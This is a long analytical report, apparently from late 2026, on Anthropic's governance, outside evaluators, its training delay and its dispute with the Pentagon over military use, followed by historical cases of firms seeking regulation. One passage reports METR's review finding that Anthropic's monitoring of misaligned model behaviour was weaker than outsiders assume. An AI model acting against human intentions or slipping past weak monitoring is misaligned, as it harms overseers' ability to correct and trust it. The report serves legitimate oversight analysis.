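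The trustees are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. All are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not a safety body. They also come partly from a small circle. Shah was formerly a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the safety policy and is married to Daniela Amodei. This is not improper, but a trustee may find it harder to overrule people he has known for years.

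The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, so each pledge is worth about $16 billion. This would be a very large sacrifice, and irreversible once the money has gone. But the founders would give up very little of their power. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

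Anthropic's structure removes one common excuse for not delaying a model, since angry shareholders can't vote Amodei out. The commercial pressure on him comes from other sources, including commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is growing fast, but these commitments still make a long pause hard to afford.

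### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model by limiting access to some organisations. The restriction also brought it publicity and closer ties with those organisations, so the net cost is hard to estimate. A company that cared only about revenue might still have released the model at once. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

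The new safety policy apparently didn't require the restriction. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had dropped its references to cyber operations, two months before Anthropic cited hacking as its reason for holding back a model. Anthropic deserves credit for showing better judgment in April than its written rules did, but outsiders can check whether a company has followed a rule much more easily than they can predict its judgment.

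### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly on its September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

Gyges (2026) had already criticised the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was not independent, had too few staff, and held no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived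 with or dated.

Karpf's objection is about who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic matches those salaries, they will depend on Anthropic. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law makes them. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

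Anthropic partly agrees. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pays Accenture for its work, and that it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which answers part of Karpf's objection but not the part about future jobs.

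METR's own publications are the best evidence on whether it has been captured. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

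METR wrote this fairly light review before the new access began and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but didn't remove a word. Such a blunt review is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR is merely Anthropic's friend. Its conclusion also weakens the companies' case. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as Anthropic makes them stronger, unless the safeguards improve at least as fast.

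The new arrangement gives METR more freedom. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work with company equipment and can publish without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It soon did so with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

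Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a good reason from a safety point of view, but a company would also want the same thing for purely commercial reasons. Readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, though, which gives Anthropic some reason to limit its redactions.

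The evaluators cost Anthropic little money, but the company gives up a fair amount of control over its reputation. No law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic can end it at any time. However, it can't recall a critical report that METR has already published, and ending the access right after one would look terrible. The commitment is therefore probably somewhat harder to abandon than Gyges suggests, though METR can describe a danger but has no power to stop a training run.

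### Six weeks in the race

The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

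Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, which will benefit the model that starts training in January.

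This estimate is damaging if the aim was to slow AI down, as the title of Amodei's essay suggests. It is less damaging to his stated reason for the delay, that security and alignment weren't good enough to start. Six weeks of work on those problems could be valuable even if the dangerous capabilities arrive almost on time. Outsiders can judge that only if Anthropic shows what it fixed.

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones may do more. Lifland reports that a wait of this length, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has voluntarily accepted. That would delay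 the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), though share prices move for many reasons and investors may simply have liked other parts of the plan. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It would have sent a stronger signal by announcing the delay before it sold the shares, when buyers could still have offered less.

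The delay does go further than the share filing had suggested. Mowshowitz had read the filing in October as ruling out pacing unless the whole industry joined in, but a month later Anthropic slowed down by itself, at least slightly. The delay is also in tension with the argument for version 3.0. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February partly because a company that stopped alone would fall behind, yet in November it decided it could wait six weeks.

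That makes it harder to argue that Anthropic cannot make any commitment unless its rivals make it too. For instance, it could commit to a fixed delay whenever METR finds its safeguards inadequate. A fixed delay would limit what Anthropic gives up, and Amodei would no longer be the only person who could decide that a delay was necessary.

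## The retreat from bans on military use

It is easier to compare how well AI companies kept their promises about military use than how well they kept their safety policies, which differ widely. Google, OpenAI and Meta each published rules against at least some military uses of their AI, and all three loosened them within the same thirteen months. Anthropic loosened its rules too, but in February 2026 it refused to loosen them further, and the American government punished it.

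Google's rule came from a staff protest in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and that June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles that listed things Google would not build, including weapons. The promise was narrower than people often remember, because Pichai said Google would still help armed forces with work such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

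### Old rules and new ones

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | From June 2018: no weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | February 2025: no list of banned uses, only a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |
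| OpenAI | Until January 2024: no "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: customers may not "develop or use weapons" or harm people, but may do other military work | Simpler rules, and some national security work fits the mission |
| Meta | Until November 2024: nobody may use its Llama models for military purposes or warfare | November 2024: an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors | American security, and keeping American open models ahead of China's |
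| Anthropic | Until June 2024: no weapons, domestic surveillance or malicious hacking, with no exception for governments | June 2024: selected agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Limits should fit an agency's public mission and legal powers |

OpenAI gave the least convincing reason. A ban on all military use is simpler than a ban on weapons because nobody has to decide what counts as a weapon. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American maker of drones and autonomous weapons, on systems that detect and bring down hostile drones. OpenAI said this was consistent with its policy because the systems weren't designed to harm people. That may be right, but the old ban on all military use would clearly have ruled out the work.

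Anthropic moved in the same direction by smaller steps. In November 2024 it agreed to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Few people reading Anthropic's 2024 policy would have expected this, though the company could reply that an attack the government has authorised isn't malicious hacking.

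In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of documents that his news site, The Intercept, obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses that included "warfighting". The Pentagon was also paying for their expertise in forecasting the risks of future AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts the companies' skill at such forecasts.

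### Why they changed

Google and Meta both cited rival states to justify the change. Meta had a specific reason, because three days before its announcement Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, which anyone can download. It made little sense to forbid American soldiers to use a model that Meta couldn't stop Chinese soldiers from using. Google's reason is harder to accept as a full explanation, because China had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 almost a year before Google promised not to build weapons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have changed more minds, since it made defence work far more respectable among engineers.

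Political pressure explains only part of the retreat. OpenAI dropped its ban under President Biden, and Meta announced its exception the day before the November 2024 election. Google's change looks more like a response to political pressure, because it revised its principles two weeks after Trump's inauguration and dropped its diversity hiring targets the next day.

The money was small at first. A contract worth $200 million over two years would add about 0.03% to Google's annual revenue. In late 2024, Fortune (2024) described most of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but said the relationship with Silicon Valley could become huge. The companies were probably more interested in that later business than in the first contracts.

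Imitation seems to explain the timing best. Meta's exception, Anthropic's deal with Palantir, OpenAI's with Anduril and Google's new principles all came within three months. Once one company sells to the Pentagon, a rival that abstains loses the business and any influence over how soldiers use the technology, without keeping AI out of the military. Amodei's race to the top can also lower standards, since competitors can copy a relaxed rule as easily as a strict one, and a relaxed rule brings in money.

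### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run one and that a mistake could be terrible. This is an expert's argument about today's technology. He also wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, so Anthropic would presumably drop this limit once the models improved.

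His argument about surveillance was more of a moral one. He said existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, a government agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers. AI could combine these with other records into a file on everyone in a city, and better models would make the problem worse.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon or its affiliates. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to buy.

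Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and announced the label. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

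On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause dangerous training, arguing in part that one company can't hold back alone. It could have made the same argument against its limits on weapons and surveillance, because its rivals were ready to take its place, but it kept those limits. One likely difference is that Anthropic would have fallen behind the leading AI developers if it had paused training, but not if it lost the Pentagon as a customer.

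### OpenAI's agreement

On the day of the deadline, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). That night he announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon.

The terms OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses of its models but ruled out directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Critics objected that this limit depended on Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon began to require less human control, OpenAI's limit would weaken, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", though he later apologised for its tone. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Altman soon added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans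 and admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

In September The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would turn down as few military requests as possible. The phrase appears in a contract document, and a separate paper signed on 6 February records that OpenAI agreed to that document. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase wasn't in any "current" contract, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier one.

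Other companies also accepted the Pentagon's terms. DW reported that in May the Pentagon signed agreements covering its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle to the list and quotes the announcement's phrase "lawful operational use". Google's staff had forced it out of Project Maven eight years earlier. None of these companies fully followed the example Anthropic had set at considerable risk to itself, though OpenAI may have followed part of it.

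### How people reacted

Many customers took Anthropic's side, at least briefly. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time. Another firm, Sensor Tower, estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. Few people normally uninstall an app on any given day, so a large percentage rise can still mean a small share of its users. Some people probably downloaded Claude only because they had just heard of it.

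The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon at the main stage of the Washington case. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and several technology trade associations.

Little of this support is deference to Anthropic's moral judgment. The trade associations had reason to fear that the government would treat their own members the same way, and the civil liberties groups opposed mass surveillance long before Anthropic existed. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in their brief even though it was a competitor, but they too may have already agreed with it.

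### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

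Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and that this was illegal retaliation for speech. She based this partly on the government's behaviour. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Federal agencies later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work.

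The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because of the second law. In September Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second label, which rests on a 2018 government purchasing law that defines a risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because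 she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. At the hearing in May she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, which seems to contradict Lin's finding. Both findings could be partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop as well.

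On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

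### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was a small loss, worth at most about $100 million a year when Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $14 billion. Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic was much more dangerous. Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply the computers on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic might not have survived.

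The government soon retreated from that reading. Its lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the company also gained customers and a reputation for standing firm, and the dispute didn't prevent its record share offering in November. Anthropic quite possibly ended up richer because it refused.

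How strongly a refusal signals sincerity, however, depends on what the company expected when it acted, and Hegseth had told Amodei roughly what would happen. Even a cynical chief executive might have refused in order to keep staff who had joined because of Anthropic's principles. But he could probably have kept most of them by signing terms like OpenAI's and announcing that the red lines were safe. Amodei turned down that sort of compromise while the government was threatening to cut his company off from its suppliers. This is probably the best evidence so far that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say.

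The refusal was much narrower than admirers sometimes suggest. Anthropic had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and cyberattacks. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, although Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity. Both limits were only written terms, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do and has no technical means of stopping it.

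Anthropic also accepted a good deal of use of Claude in warfare. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. After the label, the military kept using Claude to help choose targets in Iran, McNamee reported, citing the Washington Post. Claude ran in the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's employees had refused to work on.

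### Who should draw the line

Behind Hegseth's insults was a serious objection that Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how their armed forces fight, and that Amodei was not elected. According to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon's position was that it "must be the one to decide what functions are safe". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

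The best evidence for this objection is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because an officer facing an incoming missile shouldn't have to call Anthropic first.

Refusing to sell something is different from deciding what the buyer may do. A doctor who won't take part in an execution doesn't overrule the court that ordered it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of the deadline. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon did not need to punish Anthropic to keep control of the military.

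This reply works only while the Pentagon has other suppliers. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" for its classified work, which gave Anthropic more influence than it would have had in a crowded market. And if every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's limits, as its theory of a race to the top encourages, their separate refusals would amount to a veto over military policy. The limits are easiest to defend democratically when rivals don't adopt them, but in that case they protect very few people.

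The surveillance limit has its own democratic justification, since voters can't easily hold a government to account if it is watching all of them. But Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date is an argument for changing the law. Congress could ban both uses outright, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company's models it bought.

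## DuPont, BP and Facebook as firms that asked for regulation

Companies were asking governments to regulate them long before any AI company did. DuPont backed a treaty restricting one of its own chemicals in 1986, BP's chief executive called for action on climate change in 1997, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg asked for new internet rules in 2019. DuPont's request helped produce one of the most successful environmental treaties. BP's and Facebook's requests achieved much less, and Facebook later complained about some of the laws that followed.

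### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays, under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

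DuPont responded in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. Greenpeace quotes the advertisement in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. The pledge left DuPont to judge when the evidence was good enough. DuPont also urged Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that more than 200,000 American jobs were at stake.

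DuPont soon lost the argument over aerosols. Manufacturers of consumer products dropped CFCs, and American regulators then phased them out of most sprays. European governments rejected this approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, the company helped organise a trade association to resist them.

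British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international agreement to limit CFC emissions, although it still saw no immediate hazard. It said substitutes could be on the market in about five years if there were incentives. A year later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The treaty froze production from 1990 and cut consumption by 20% by 1994 and by another 30% by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

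DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think money and the threat of American law mattered too. Ordinary CFCs had become a poor business, with prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them. Most customers would barely notice the increase. In an invented example, if a $600 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute at seven times the price would add $12.

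But profits can't fully explain why DuPont asked for regulation. It spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It then stopped funding the work because nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. A law restricting CFCs could have created a market for substitutes in 1980, but DuPont was campaigning against such a law.

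By 1986 a law had become much more likely. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine building up, and a DuPont manager believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already had to obey rules that its European competitors didn't have to follow. A treaty would bind those competitors too, and its timetable would be easier. Fear of another set of purely American rules is probably the best explanation of why DuPont changed sides when it did, and the substitutes made the change affordable.

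Scientific evidence better explains DuPont's next step. In February 1988 three senators challenged the company to honour its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. An international panel then found that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe. Before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The article cites officials who linked the reversal directly to the panel's findings.

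The price of substitutes hadn't changed in those three weeks. But the panel's report also made tougher regulation more likely, so the effect of the evidence is hard to separate from that of the expected law. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs also expected rivals to withdraw from the business if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit.

Falkner focuses more on what happened after the treaty. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on the chemical companies to tell them how quickly the world could give up CFCs. A company that had asked for regulation could therefore keep influencing it through its control of the substitutes. DuPont put more than $45 million into substitutes in 1989 alone. It expanded production of HCFCs, which still do some damage to ozone, while its British rival ICI moved faster to HFCs,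 which were thought to do none. American and European negotiators then began to disagree about how soon to phase out HCFCs, and most Europeans wanted to go faster.

DuPont still didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed windfall profits from the shortage of CFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. The electronics industry, which had bought DuPont's most profitable CFC as a cleaning fluid, switched to water-based methods or stopped cleaning its circuit boards. Even so, DuPont later backed a phase-out of HFCs, which warm the climate. One of its managers explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. Congress passed an HFC law in 2020.

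### BP and the price of carbon

In May 1997 John Browne, BP's chief executive, said at Stanford University that the time to consider climate policy was "when the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof. He added that BP had reached that point (Browne, 1997, *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says*). An anonymous industry figure told the Los Angeles Times, "He's out of the church" (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*). In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalls that other chief executives asked whether he had lost the plot, while some campaigners accused BP of greenwash.

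After Browne's speech, BP promised to cut its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and gave each business unit a limited number of permits to emit carbon dioxide. A unit that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. BP met the target by the end of 2001 and said the savings were worth about $650 million. It also argued for emissions trading in Britain and Europe. The European Union started a scheme in 2005, in which nearly all the permits were free at first.

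In 2000 BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", which was hard to defend because the company still earned nearly all its money from oil and gas.

BP belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations whose draft became the model for a 2009 bill to cap national emissions and let companies trade permits. But BP's support depended on generous free permits, and the company stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the bill that summer. The House passed the bill, the Senate never voted on it, and BP left the partnership in February 2010.

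In 2018 Washington State voters rejected a fee of $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. BP, which owned the state's largest refinery, spent about $13 million to defeat the fee, more than any other opponent. BP said it still wanted a price on carbon but that this plan exempted too many other polluters. The exemptions were a real flaw, but most carbon prices that can pass a legislature have them. In 2021 BP supported a cap-and-trade law that passed in the same state and gave refineries most of their early permits free.

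BP's voluntary targets were easier to abandon than a law would have been. In 2020 the company planned to cut oil and gas production by about 40% by 2030. In February 2023, after a year of record profits, it reduced the planned cut to 25%. Two years later it dropped the cut, and chief executive Murray Auchincloss said BP had gone "too far, too fast" (Webb and Anchondo, 2025, *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*). The new target for 2030 was 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day, compared with 2.36 million in 2024 (Argus Media, 2025, *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset*), so BP mostly planned to keep production level.

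The activist investor Elliott had built a stake of about 5% in BP before the company announced in 2025 that it would cut planned annual spending on renewable energy by more than $5 billion, Reuters reported in *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025). Research on American companies suggests that investor pressure affects politics too. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) compared similar energy-related firms between 2012 and 2020 and found that publicly traded companies opposed climate policy more than private ones did, and that companies with dispersed or impatient owners opposed it more than those with large, patient ones. The study measured opposition mainly through campaign contributions, which are an imperfect guide to a company's view of any particular law.

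### Facebook's call for new rules

On 30 March 2019 Zuckerberg published an article in the Washington Post asking for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy rules like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Two weeks earlier, a gunman had used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch. American regulators were also investigating Facebook's handling of personal data, and that July they fined the company $5 billion.

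Four weeks before his article appeared, the Observer had reported on leaked documents showing that Facebook lobbied politicians around the world against data protection laws, including the GDPR while it was still a draft. Facebook may have changed its mind about the GDPR after learning to live with it. It had also already paid to comply, so extending the law would cost it less than it would cost companies that hadn't.

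Facebook then spent heavily on advertisements saying that it supported updated internet regulations and that Congress had last passed comprehensive ones in 1996. The advertisements were vague about which bill Congress should pass. In March 2021 Zuckerberg made a more specific proposal about the American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He suggested that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal material. Facebook already had such systems. He proposed easier standards for smaller companies, which partly answers the charge that he wanted to burden them.

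Facebook was less supportive of laws that let its users sue. It lobbied to weaken a 2008 Illinois law that required companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. Trade groups that Facebook belonged to wanted a national privacy law that would override stricter state laws.

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and journalists thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. One slide said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that many teenagers said Instagram helped them with other problems. According to other documents, staff warned that changes to the news feed rewarded angry posts, and Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes they proposed.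 Haugen told Congress that Facebook wanted lawmakers to get stuck in a long debate over the details of different bills. After her Senate testimony, Facebook again said it was time for Congress to act.

The European Union and Britain passed major laws on online platforms in 2022 and 2023, but both were working on them before Haugen came forward. In the United States, the Senate voted 91 to 3 in July 2024 for a bill to protect children online. NetChoice, a trade group that includes Facebook's parent company, Meta, opposed the bill, which expired without a House vote. Meta preferred laws that made app stores check users' ages, which would leave most of the work to Apple and Google. Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025.

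By then Zuckerberg, who had asked for rules on harmful content, had changed his tone. In January 2025 he complained that Europe's laws were "institutionalizing censorship" and said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that went after American companies.

### When companies support a law

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argues that a company's support for regulation depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from a law and on how much pressure for regulation it feels. He derives four strategies from these two factors.

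| | Little pressure for a law | Strong pressure for a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company would lose | Oppose it | Hedge, by supporting a milder version |
| The company would gain | Stay out of it | Support it |

DuPont in 1980 belongs in the top left. BP's support for the 2009 bill looks like hedging, because the EPA was preparing to regulate greenhouse gases if Congress didn't. Hedging is less stable than real support, since the company has no reason to keep backing regulation once the threat has gone.

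Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* models two firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to make. In her basic model, the cleaner firm gains from a law only if the law raises its rival's cost per unit by more than twice as much as its own. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, both firms start with no costs and the price is $30 minus the number of units they sell together.

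| | Added cost per unit, clean firm | Added cost per unit, dirty firm | Clean firm's profit | Dirty firm's profit |
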